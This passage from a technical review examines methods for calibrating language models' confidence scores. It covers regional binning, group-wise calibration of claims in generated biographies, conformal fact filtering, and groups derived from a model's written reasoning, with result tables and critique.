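| SciQ | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
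| TriviaQA | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.182 | 0.192 |
| Mean | 0.463 | 0.428 | 0.412 | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.182 | 0.180 |

The paper's headline result is an improvement of "around 10-40%" in QA-calibration, stated without a baseline. This roughly fits a comparison with Platt scaling, where the best of the three new methods lowers the error by 10% to 49% across the 20 combinations of dataset, model and prompt. The reduction from the raw score is larger, at 44% to 77%.

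On average, Platt scaling alone achieved about three quarters of the hierarchical version's reduction in error relative to the raw score. The hierarchical version had a lower error than Platt scaling in all 20 combinations. QA binning without the curve was worse than Platt scaling in six of them.

### How much comes from the regions

HB has a higher error than the raw score on three datasets, which is surprising because plain calibration usually works well on stated confidence. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), for example, a plain method reduced the average calibration error on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029.

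That figure pools all answers, so large errors could remain inside regions. If a share $p$ of the answers with score $p$ is correct overall, the average absolute gap over the regions is at most $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.5. The gap reaches this limit only if every region contains only right or only wrong answers at that score. HB's error of 0.466 on SciQ is close to the limit, but regions that separated right from wrong answers that well would have made QA binning almost perfect, and it was far from that.

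Sampling noise is a more likely explanation. Manggala and colleagues tried to give HB as many bins as QA binning has across all its regions. If there are 16 regions with five bins each, QA binning has 80 combinations of region and score, with about 15 of SciQ's roughly 1,160 test answers in each. HB would have 80 score levels that can each occur in any region, making 1,280 combinations with about one test answer each. With one answer per combination, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 shows a gap of 0.5. With 15 answers, the average gap from noise is about 0.1. The same problem would affect scaling-binning, so Platt scaling is probably the fairest of the plain baselines.

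Even the gain over Platt scaling may owe little to differences between regions. The pooled version cannot account for differences in accuracy between regions, yet its mean error was 0.182, almost the same as the hierarchical version's 0.180. The pooled version had the lower error in 12 of the 20 combinations and tied in one. The comparison is imperfect because each version had its own choice of depth and bin size.

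Two other results support using separate regions. Manggala and colleagues examined a tree with only four regions for OpenBookQA answers from Mistral, which leaves about 120 test answers in each. QA binning was better calibrated than HB in all four. They also report that the best tree depth was never zero, so a single region was never the best choice. However, they searched only trees with three to ten bins per region, which may have ruled out a single region for the larger datasets.

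All these errors were measured on the same regions that the methods used for calibration. This is a fair check of the guarantee because the test answers are new, but it favours the new methods and does not show that scores are right for topics a user would recognise. In one OpenBookQA setting, Manggala and colleagues tried a different embedding model and a different way of dividing the space. The best of the new methods beat Platt scaling by 0.045 to 0.060 in all four combinations, so the result does not depend on DistilBERT or the kd-tree. But the evaluation regions changed along with the calibration regions, so these tests were not independent either. MMLU's subject labels would allow an independent test like the one by Detommaso and colleagues.

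### Selective answering

In selective answering, the software shows only answers whose scores reach a threshold. This tests whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Zhao and colleagues criticise the usual calibration measure because it does not assess this separation.

Manggala and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to 1, recorded the accuracy of the answers at or above it, and took the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better. They chose the depth and bin sizes to make this area as large as possible on the validation data. The averages over models and prompts are:

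| Dataset | Raw | HB | Scaling-binning | Platt scaling | QA binning | Scaling QA binning, pooled | Scaling QA binning, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.567 | 0.485 | 0.407 | 0.408 | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.571 |
| MMLU | 0.258 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.239 | 0.227 | 0.284 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.329 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.314 | 0.324 |
| SciQ | 0.432 | 0.318 | 0.198 | 0.229 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.415 |
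| TriviaQA | 0.471 | 0.384 | 0.285 | 0.236 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.462 |
| Mean | 0.411 | 0.315 | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.411 |

The hierarchical version and the raw score have the same mean, 0.411, and the raw score has the highest average on three of the five datasets. The paper claims "up to 30%" better selective answering, which is close to the largest single gain over the raw score, 34%. QA binning achieved that gain on MMLU with Gemma and numerical confidences, making it the result of the best of three methods in the most favourable of 20 combinations. The paper also says that the new methods consistently outperform the baselines. This is true of the hierarchical version against the plain methods on average, but the raw score beat the hierarchical version in seven combinations.

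The large gains over plain calibration partly reflect the measure. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so the most confident half contains the same answers before and after. Yet the area falls from 0.411 to 0.247. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. If thresholds that no answer reaches count as zero, the area is $0.9\times0.3=0.27$. Calibration moves every score to 0.3, and the area drops to 0.09, although the scores now match the model's accuracy and separate right answers from wrong ones no worse than before.

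The area also does not reflect how many answers remain above each threshold, so a few high scores can raise it considerably. The usual alternative is to plot the error rate against the share of questions answered. Manggala and colleagues avoided this plot because their scores contain many ties. For a developer, the most useful figure would be the share of questions answered at a fixed accuracy, such as 90%.

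The hierarchical version does match the raw score's area with much better calibrated scores, and it beats the pooled version in 14 of the 20 combinations. This is better evidence than the calibration errors that accounting for regional differences helps.

### Regions compared with overlapping groups

Calibration is simpler when the regions are separate. It does not require choosing an order of corrections or a tolerance at which a loop might stop too early. Each region's calibrator can also be fitted and checked independently.

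The drawback of separate regions is that each label counts towards only one of them. With overlapping groups, a labelled answer about school chemistry helps to estimate accuracy on both chemistry questions and school-level questions. Separate regions would need one region for each combination of subject and level, which leaves fewer labels in each. A deeper kd-tree also leaves fewer labels per region. With 5,000 labels and at least 50 per bin, 32 regions have about 156 labels each, enough for three bins. With 64 regions, each has only about 78 labels, enough for a single bin, so all answers in a region get the same score.

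Scaling QA binning reduces the noise in small regions, but it cannot calibrate a topic that the tree has split across several regions. Manggala and colleagues present their work as a complement to multicalibration and suggest extending it to overlapping groups by adapting the algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues.

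## Claims in long texts, checked by known attributes

A 150-word biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so Liu and Wu (2024) gave each claim its own confidence score in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They had language models write biographies and formed overlapping groups based on known attributes of the person described, such as sex and nationality. They posted the study in July 2024 and published it at a conference on uncertainty in AI in July 2025.

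### From a biography to labelled claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the procedure for splitting and labelling. A language model rewrites each sentence as short statements that carry one piece of information each, so that supported and unsupported claims in the same sentence get separate labels. In one example, a sentence listing three television programmes in which Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared yields eight statements. Human fact-checkers found support in Wikipedia for her appearance in one programme but not in the other two.

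The fact-checkers cost about $4 per biography. When two of them labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which model wrote it.

At that price, labeling one model's biographies in Liu and Wu's study would have cost about $34,000, so they automated the work. Llama 2 7B Chat splits each biography into claims. A search tool then retrieves passages from an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and Llama 2 checks whether they support the claim. A second model estimates how likely the claim's wording is, given Wikipedia's text. In the version by Min and colleagues, a claim counts as correct only if it passes both checks.

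### Groups from Wikidata

Liu and Wu took 8,541 people from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and looked up each person in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They used five attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of Wikidata properties | Under 25; 25–49; 50–99; 100 or more |
| Nationality | Asia and Pacific; Europe and Middle East; North America; Latin America and Africa |
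| Sex or gender | As recorded in Wikidata |
| Professional sport | Yes; no |
| Entry in the film database IMDb | Yes; no |

The number of properties is a proxy for how much information about the person is available online. Each value defines a group, and so does each pair of values from different attributes, such as women with fewer than 25 properties. Liu and Wu excluded groups with less than 5% of the test set, leaving 77. Each person has five values, which form ten pairs, and so belongs to up to 15 groups.

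A developer may care about these groups directly, unlike embedding clusters, for example by wanting confidence scores to be as reliable for women as for men. Assigning people to the groups also doesn't require a language model's judgement, which self-annotation relies on. However, the software has to match the name in the prompt to the right entry, and it cannot assign groups to someone who has no entry.

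The attributes describe the person, so all the claims in a biography belong to the same groups, whether they give a birth date or a list of film roles, and whether they come early or late. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were wrong significantly more often than those near the start. Liu and Wu could have added a claim's position as another attribute, since it is easy to record.

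### How plain calibration fails inside groups

Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, both from 2023 and long superseded, generated the biographies. Llama's contained 206,620 claims and Mistral's 297,714. Liu and Wu assigned 80% of the people to the calibration set and the rest to the test set, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

They tested three raw scores. The first, self-consistency, is the share of four additional biographies of the same person that contain the claim. The second is the True/False score. The third, stated confidence, is the model's average rating of the claim on a scale from 1 to 5, weighted by the token probability of each rating. All methods used five score levels.

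The plain methods were HB and Platt scaling, which here fits a shift and slope to the raw score itself. IGHB adds groups to HB, and GCULR adds them to Platt scaling. The table gives the squared calibration error (gASCE) in whichever group was worst for each method:

| Model and raw score | Raw | HB | Platt scaling | IGHB | GCULR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, self-consistency | 0.423 | 0.077 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
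| Llama, True/False | 0.207 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama, stated confidence | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Mistral, self-consistency | 0.437 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, True/False | 0.123 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Mistral, stated confidence | 0.338 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

Platt scaling has a low error when the test pools all claims, but a much higher one in the worst group. For Llama's self-consistency scores, the squared calibration error is 0.00022 overall and 0.058 in the worst group. These correspond to typical gaps between score and accuracy of 0.015 and 0.24. Liu and Wu report that the worst-group error is 263 times the overall error, but that ratio compares squared errors, and the typical gap is about 16 times as large.

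With self-consistency scores, the worst group for both models was people from Europe and the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. Their scores are almost certainly too high, because plain calibration matches the average accuracy and accuracy falls steeply for obscure people. In tests by Min and colleagues, the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known.

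Prominence seems to matter much more than sex. The five groups that gained most from the grouped methods all consist of people with few properties. Platt scaling had an error of 0.024 on Llama's claims about women with few properties, but only 0.001 on its claims about women without an IMDb entry. Liu and Wu did not run GCULR with the number of properties alone, so it is unclear how much the other four attributes add.

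### What the groups recover

GCULR reduces the worst-group error by 88% to 92% compared with Platt scaling, and IGHB reduces it by 74% to 81% compared with HB. The typical remaining gap is about 0.07 to 0.09 with GCULR and 0.11 to 0.13 with IGHB. On self-consistency scores, IGHB improved on HB in all 77 groups. GCULR had slightly higher error than Platt scaling in a few groups, but the errors in those groups stayed at or below about 0.004.

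GCULR guarantees only multiaccuracy, so it is surprising that it did better than IGHB on this measure. A likely reason is that the main error is simple. If the scores for obscure people are too high at every level, one adjustment per group corrects most of the error.

Over all claims, the grouped methods also had a lower calibration error than their plain counterparts in five of the six settings, the exception being Llama's stated confidence. Liu and Wu conclude that group information is worth collecting even for someone who does not need equal reliability across groups. The calibration errors are weak support for this, because Platt scaling already had typical gaps of only 0.01 to 0.02. The Brier scores over all of Llama's claims are better evidence:

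| Raw score | Raw | HB | Platt scaling | IGHB | GCULR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.475 | 0.169 | 0.152 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| True/False | 0.274 | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| Stated confidence | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.150 |

GCULR beats the better plain method by 0.008 to 0.011 here. The largest such advantage in Detommaso and colleagues' main short-answer results was 0.0042.

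Stated confidence with groups (0.150) also did slightly better than self-consistency without them (0.152). Self-consistency requires four extra biographies per person. Writing, splitting and comparing them took over a minute of GPU time per person in Liu and Wu's setup, while looking up five attributes takes far less compute.

HB is a poor baseline in this study. Its error over all of Llama's claims with self-consistency is 0.0088, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.09. With about 165,000 calibration claims in five bins, sampling noise should produce a gap of well under 0.01, so the cause may be an implementation detail. Some of IGHB's lead over HB comes from repairing this error, so Platt scaling is the fairer comparison for both grouped methods.

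### When to stop correcting

IGHB had a lower Brier score than HB in every setting of this study, although it did worse than HB on all six short-answer datasets in the main results of Detommaso and colleagues. One difference is the sample size. A group with 5% of Llama's calibration claims has about 8,300 of them, or an average of 1,650 per score level. The group's claims come from only about 340 biographies, and a model that confuses one person with another gets many claims wrong at once, so 1,650 claims give less information than 1,650 independent labels would. Even so, each score level in the group has much more data than in most short-answer experiments.

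The stopping rule is also different. In theory, IGHB continues until every group is within the tolerance $\alpha$. Liu and Wu found this too conservative in practice, so their algorithm compares the largest weighted squared error on the calibration set in each round with that of the round before. If the error has not fallen, the algorithm steps back and stops. It also stops after 100 rounds.

Liu and Wu's rule can stop too early, because the largest error can grow from one round to the next while the Brier score keeps falling. In the earlier example with university and school mathematics, the largest weighted squared error rises from 0.0267 in round 1 to 0.0300 in round 2, because the first correction leaves the other school subjects in a separate cell. The rule would stop there and keep at most the first correction, missing more than half of the possible fall in the Brier score.

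Something similar may have happened with the biographies. IGHB left a gap of 0.11 to 0.13 in the worst group, which is hard to attribute to noise in cells of this size. GCULR, which needs no stopping rule, got the gap below 0.09 on the same claims.

The rule also can't directly detect overfitting, because it uses only the labels that produced the corrections. IGLB checks against held-out data, which is safer when cells are small. Stopping early also means the formal guarantee no longer holds, so the evidence that IGHB's scores are well calibrated within groups comes from the test set.

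### Keeping only claims that are all correct

Liu and Wu's second task is to shorten a biography until, with a set probability such as 90%, every remaining claim is correct. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this task in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), using a technique called conformal prediction:

1. For each calibration biography, find the lowest threshold at which all the claims that pass are correct. If the highest-scoring false claim has a score of 0.7, the threshold must be just above 0.7.
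2. Sort these thresholds. With 999 biographies and a target of 90%, take the 900th smallest.
3. In a new biography, delete every claim with a score below that threshold.

If the new biography comes from the same distribution as the others, there is at least a 90% probability that its own safe threshold is no higher than the chosen one. The method may delete every claim, and an empty biography counts as a success. The guarantee holds on average over all biographies, and Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the result for any one domain or user may differ significantly from the target.

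Liu and Wu adapted two group versions from *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022). One starts from the common threshold and repeatedly resets it for the group whose success rate is furthest from the target, after weighting by group size. The other predicts the threshold by regression on the biography's claim scores and the person's attributes. Both are meant to reach the target rate in every group. The 2022 paper also has a stronger version, in which the rate must hold at each threshold within each group.

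The plain methods came close to the target over all biographies but missed it by up to 10 percentage points on average across groups. The group versions reduced the average miss for both models, all three raw scores and targets from 50% to 90%, while keeping about the same number of claims. With a 90% target and self-consistency scores, these were the average misses, in percentage points, in the five groups that improved most:

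| Model | Common threshold | With groups | Regression | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.3 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Mistral | 3.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 1.7 |

The methods did best in these groups. In the five groups with the worst change, the miss grew by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average.

The gains are smaller than for calibration partly because a whole biography counts as one example. A group that makes up 5% of the test set has about 85 biographies, so even a perfect method would miss a 90% target by about 2.6 points on average in a single split. Much of the remaining error could therefore be noise.

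Liu and Wu repeated both tasks with the 683 people from the study by Min and colleagues. GCULR still had about half of Platt scaling's average group error, but the group versions of conformal prediction brought no improvement. The test set has 137 biographies, so a group that makes up 5% of it has only about seven, too few to reveal a moderate gain. The Brier scores Liu and Wu report for this smaller dataset are almost identical to those for the large one, with two of Mistral's columns swapped. This looks like a copying error, so these scores should not count as a second confirmation.

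In concurrent work, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès also required the target rate to hold within groups. According to Liu and Wu, they used five non-overlapping groups. The groups were ranges of Wikipedia page views, for 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The underlying method, from *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), also accepts overlapping groups.

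Cherian and colleagues found that using a single threshold for all biographies gave success rates that varied with the person's popularity. Their method removed this variation by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. To avoid deleting too much, they counted a biography as a success if it contained no more than three false claims. On medical questions, they allowed no false claims but let the guaranteed probability vary. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed them to keep almost all of it.

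### Automatic labels and a single kind of text

Liu and Wu's scores all estimate the chance that an automatic labeller will label a claim as supported by Wikipedia. Min and colleagues showed that such a labeller can estimate a model's overall share of supported claims to within 2 percentage points and still get many individual labels wrong, because claims wrongly labelled as supported offset those wrongly labelled as unsupported. For the labels to give accurate calibration within groups, these errors would have to cancel in every group and at every score level.

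Label errors that are equally common in all groups would shrink differences like those Liu and Wu found, not create them. Suppose 85% of claims about famous people and 55% of those about obscure people are true, and the labeller gets a random tenth of the labels wrong. The shares labelled true would then be 78% and 54%, so the difference would shrink from 30 points to 24.

Label errors that vary by group are more of a problem. Wikipedia covers obscure people less fully. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence for 30 claims about such people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found it for three. If half of all claims about obscure people lack support in Wikipedia and a tenth of those are true, the labels understate accuracy by 5 percentage points. This is much smaller than the 24-point gap in the worst group, though an estimate from 30 claims is imprecise.

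Nationality can also lead to labelling errors. Min and colleagues describe a false claim that the Canadian architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Their language-model judges accepted it, apparently because of his name, and only the second check rejected it. Liu and Wu's judge was Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that Min and colleagues had not tested against human labels. The same model wrote half of the biographies, so it may label its own false claims as correct. For example, its claim that Anaximander's work "has survived to the present day" was labelled correct, although only a fragment of his writing remains.

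Labels from better judges still need checking. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the much newer model Sonnet 5 compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted. A manual check changed 15 of these to "supported" or "insufficient". The check covered only the contradicted claims, so it gives no error rate for the other labels. Strong judges are also expensive. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) limited its biography tests to two small models because of the cost of labelling with GPT-4.1. Manually checking a few hundred of Liu and Wu's labels from across the groups would show whether the labeller errs more often on some people than on others.

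Biographies suit this kind of study because their claims are mostly specific and Wikipedia covers many of them. Later work on conformal prediction uses other kinds of text. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses 300 texts in each of eight categories, including cities, films, inventions and historical events, with labels from GPT-4o. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) defines its guarantee for groups such as topics or user populations.

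Liu and Wu's results do not show how large the gains would be for a legal memo or a medical summary. Such texts have no Wikidata entry with ready-made attributes, and fact-checkers may disagree more about whether a source supports a claim. A developer could group claims by area of law or patient age instead, but would have to test whether the scores' errors differ between those groups.

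## Groups drawn from the model's written reasoning

Scores that are right for a topic as a whole can still hide large, opposite errors inside it. In October 2026 Fedorova and colleagues found a clear case among Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU questions on computer security. They had already calibrated the scores by topic, and they looked at held-out answers with a score between 0.7 and 0.8. They then split these answers by whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, had seriously weighed more than one option:

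| Reasoning text | Answers | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

(The 34 is calculated from the published percentages.) The score looks well calibrated for the topic as a whole, but it is 26 points too high for the top row and 14 points too low for the middle row. Changing it to 0.50 for the top row and 0.91 for the middle row would lower the mean squared error among these 87 answers from about 0.19 to 0.15. The gap in accuracy between the two rows is more than four times its standard error, but it is probably larger than a typical gap because this example was chosen from many combinations of topic, score range and property of the reasoning.

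The remedy is to add groups based on the reasoning text to the list of topic groups, and then to run IGHB over both.

### Ten questions about the reasoning

A separate labelling model, Gemma4-31B, reads each reasoning text and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. Each question defines one group. Fedorova and colleagues used the same ten on all four benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of "yes" among the 14,609 test answers:

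| Property | What the labelling model looks for | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit uncertainty | Doubt about the answer or a fact needed for it | 53% |
| Explicit certainty | A statement of high confidence | 3% |
| Knowledge gap or guess | A needed fact that the model does not know, barely remembers or guesses | 36% |
| Multiple plausible answers | At least two answers taken seriously, with a reason for each | 45% |
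| Reasoned elimination | A candidate answer rejected for a stated reason | 51% |
| Self-correction | An earlier claim or calculation withdrawn or revised | 27% |
| Independent check | A key step tested by another method or a counterexample | 17% |
| Problem with the question | A complaint that the question is ambiguous or faulty | 8% |
| Uncertainty with a decisive answer | A firm answer despite unresolved doubts | 47% |
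| Unresolved internal conflict | A contradiction noticed but not settled | 3% |

The wording excludes superficial matches. Listing the options does not count as weighing several answers, and the word "wait" does not count as self-correction unless a revision follows.

Gemma4-31B was given only the reasoning text and the ten questions, not the original question, the separately extracted answer, the answer key or the raw score. This keeps information about the correct answers out of the groups, though perhaps not completely. Reasoning text often restates the question and usually makes the answer clear, and Gemma4-31B is a much larger model than Qwen3-8B. Its judgement that a rival answer was plausible may partly reflect what it learned about the subject in training. Asking Gemma4-31B directly whether each answer is correct would have been a useful comparison, since a developer who can run it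 on every reasoning text could also use it as a judge.

### When informative groups help

Topic groups can be externally important, as medical questions are for a hospital, but nobody needs scores to be right specifically for answers in which the model corrected itself. Fedorova and colleagues call a group like this internally important if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss, either while the scores are being corrected or afterward.

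The proposition that only such groups can lower the final Brier score has a short proof. Suppose that the extra groups never have the largest correction, that ties go to the existing groups, and that the extra groups are within the tolerance at the end. IGHB then makes the same corrections in the same order as it would without the extra groups, and stops at the same point. The final confidence scores are therefore identical, and so is the Brier score.

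Adding an informative group can make the final scores worse, as it did in the earlier example with three kinds of answer. A different order of corrections would have given all three kinds exactly the right score, but IGHB did not find it because it always makes the correction with the largest immediate improvement.

On each of the four benchmarks, IGHB at some step chose a correction for a reasoning group over every available topic correction. Fedorova and colleagues applied that correction and the best topic correction separately to the same scores. In all four cases, the reasoning correction lowered the Brier score on held-out answers more than the topic correction did.

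### Brier scores on four benchmarks

Qwen3-8B answered each question once, with its reasoning mode on and no access to documents. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, an answer counted as correct if it picked the right option. On TriviaQA and PopQA, it had to match an accepted answer exactly after normalisation, so some correct answers in unusual wording may have counted as wrong. The raw score was the True/False score, and its prompt did not include the reasoning.

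The table adds the Brier score of a constant equal to the model's overall accuracy:

| Benchmark | Share correct | Constant | HB | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.4% | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21.1% | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

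Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 11.3% on MMLU, 15.0% on MMLU-Pro, 12.4% on TriviaQA and 4.5% on PopQA. The gains on the first three benchmarks were 0.015 to 0.024, several times the standard error of each score (0.003 to 0.004). The gain on PopQA was 0.005, only slightly larger than the standard error, so a paired test on the individual answers would be needed to tell whether it is real.

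The gains on the first three benchmarks are also several times the largest gain from using groups in the main short-answer results of Detommaso and colleagues.

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, HB beats the constant score by only 0.002, so the True/False score hardly separates right answers from wrong ones once plain calibration has removed the overconfidence. The groups had a lot of room for improvement because the raw score was so weak. A better score might leave less to gain, and the obvious candidate is one that takes the reasoning into account from the start. *CALIBER* (2026) goes in that direction by training a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another afterwards. On one set of mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that elicits a single confidence. Unlike groups, this approach requires training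 the model.

### Calibration error by topic

The next table gives the calibration error (gASCE) on the topic groups, first the mean over topics and then the worst topic:

| Benchmark | HB | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.011 / 0.061 | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.010 / 0.029 | 0.010 / 0.030 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.027 / 0.133 | 0.015 / 0.066 | 0.018 / 0.092 | 0.014 / 0.058 |
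| TriviaQA | 0.022 / 0.084 | 0.014 / 0.046 | 0.017 / 0.057 | 0.014 / 0.066 |
| PopQA | 0.041 / 0.436 | 0.009 / 0.090 | 0.032 / 0.192 | 0.012 / 0.096 |

HB's error in its worst PopQA topic is 0.436, which is a typical gap of 0.66 between score and accuracy. The difference between HB's Brier score and the constant's implies that HB's scores on PopQA have a standard deviation of only about 0.13 around 0.21, so that topic is almost certainly one where the model is usually right and the scores are far too low. Topic groups cut the error to 0.090, which is still a typical gap of 0.30. Some of that gap is noise, because a topic may have as few as 40 or so test answers.

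On MMLU, little error is left to remove. An average topic has about 160 test answers. If their scores spread over all ten bins, noise alone would produce a measured error of about 0.007, close to the 0.008 and 0.010 in the table.

Reasoning groups gave lower mean and worst-topic error than HB on all four benchmarks, even though the fit never used the topics. Fedorova and colleagues attribute this to errors that recur across subjects. They show results for answers with a raw score above 0.9 in six MMLU topics, ranging from nutrition to applied ethics. In all six, HB's score was too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not, so the same correction helps across topics.

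Based on this, their abstract suggests that the errors depend on how the model reasoned "rather than" on what the question was about. The PopQA results are evidence against that, because topic groups reduced the mean error from 0.041 to 0.009 and reasoning groups reduced it only to 0.032. The body of the paper makes the more careful claim that the errors depend on both.

### Better separation, not better calibration

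Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowers the Brier score by 0.005 to 0.024, but the mean topic error changes by at most 0.003 and rises on two benchmarks. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from the other part of the Brier score, through less variation in correctness among answers with the same score. The new scores separate right answers from wrong ones better and are about as well calibrated by topic as before.

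Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the part of this variation that better groups can remove. They call it the grouping loss: the variance of the true probabilities of being correct among answers that share a score. Nobody can observe those probabilities, but any split of the answers gives a lower bound. For a split into parts with shares $w_i$ and accuracies $q_i$, and an overall accuracy $q$,

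$$q(1-q)=\sum_i w_i\,(q_i-q)^2+\sum_i w_i\,q_i(1-q_i).$$

For the computer-security answers, this gives $0.189=0.039+0.150$. Splitting the answers by the question about several plausible answers reveals 0.039 of grouping loss. The remaining 0.150 may contain more grouping loss, which a different split could reveal, along with variation that no split can remove.

Chen and colleagues had estimated the same quantity for older models, using decision trees to find groups in the models' internal representations of the questions. Converted to the scale used here, their median estimate across 12 combinations of model, raw score and question type was about 0.004, far less than the gain over HB of 0.010 to 0.034 from topic groups in the 2026 study. One likely reason is that each of Chen and colleagues' question sets had a single form, such as asking for a person's year of birth, so there were no broad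 topics to tell apart.

Software could use the reasoning groups to show the 53 computer-security answers that are about 90% reliable and attach a warning to the other 34. With only topic groups, it has to treat all 87 alike.

### Would an ordinary classifier do as well?

If the gain is mostly separation, it may not depend on multicalibration. A classifier could predict whether the model's answer is correct from the raw score, the ten diagnostic answers and the topic memberships. Logistic regression with these inputs is essentially GCULR with a longer list of groups.

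Fedorova and colleagues did not test such a classifier. The only algorithm they tested besides IGHB was IGLB, which gave similar results. With both kinds of groups, its Brier scores were 0.112 on MMLU, 0.141 on MMLU-Pro, 0.158 on TriviaQA and 0.103 on PopQA, so the gain does not depend on the details of IGHB. A simpler method might also match it, and in the 2024 experiments GCULR was about level with IGLB.

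Other classifiers also use the written reasoning to predict whether an answer is correct. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) labels stretches of mathematical reasoning by type of thinking, such as applying or evaluating, and feeds the proportions and the transitions between types into a logistic regression. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) was 0.676, against 0.613 for the baseline. A move from applying a method to evaluating the result was the strongest sign of a correct answer. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with eight types of step, including planning, exploring and verifying. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses 30 inputs that summarise how measured uncertainty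 rises or falls along the text, so it needs no labelling model.

Fedorova and colleagues give three reasons for using the reasoning to form groups instead of putting it into the score itself. First, topic calibration holds by construction, whereas a new score would have to be recalibrated by topic. Second, the correction works with any raw score and any yes-or-no property. Third, the method does not assume that the reasoning text is an honest account. These reasons do not rule out a classifier. IGHB could treat its output as a raw score and recalibrate it by topic in one further run, and a classifier does not require honest reasoning either. On its own, though, a classifier has no check at each score level within each group. A fair comparison would test the method against a classifier followed by topic calibration, using the same labelled answers.

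### Smaller labelling models and simple word counts

Running a 31-billion-parameter model to label the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter one is expensive. Fedorova and colleagues therefore repeated the labelling with Qwen3-8B, which then judged its own reasoning, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B. They also tried four text features that need no labelling model at all: the length of the reasoning and the frequency of hedges ("perhaps"), contrasts ("however") and tentative commitments ("I think"). For each feature they chose a threshold that best separated right from wrong answers on a separate sample, which gave two groups per feature. The table shows Brier scores after IGHB with topic groups and the added groups:

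| Added groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Ten questions, Qwen3-4B | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| Ten questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| Ten questions, Gemma4-31B | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Text features | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.113 |

All three labelling models helped on every benchmark. The choice of model made no difference on PopQA, but on MMLU Qwen3-8B achieved only 40% of Gemma4-31B's gain. A larger model may read the text more accurately or add more of its own knowledge, and these results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

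The text features slightly outperformed Qwen3-8B's labels on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Except on PopQA, they also achieved about 60% of Gemma4-31B's gain with almost no computation. The thresholds used correctness labels and the ten questions did not, which may explain part of this result. Even so, a developer would do well to start with word counts and use a labelling model only if it improves on them.

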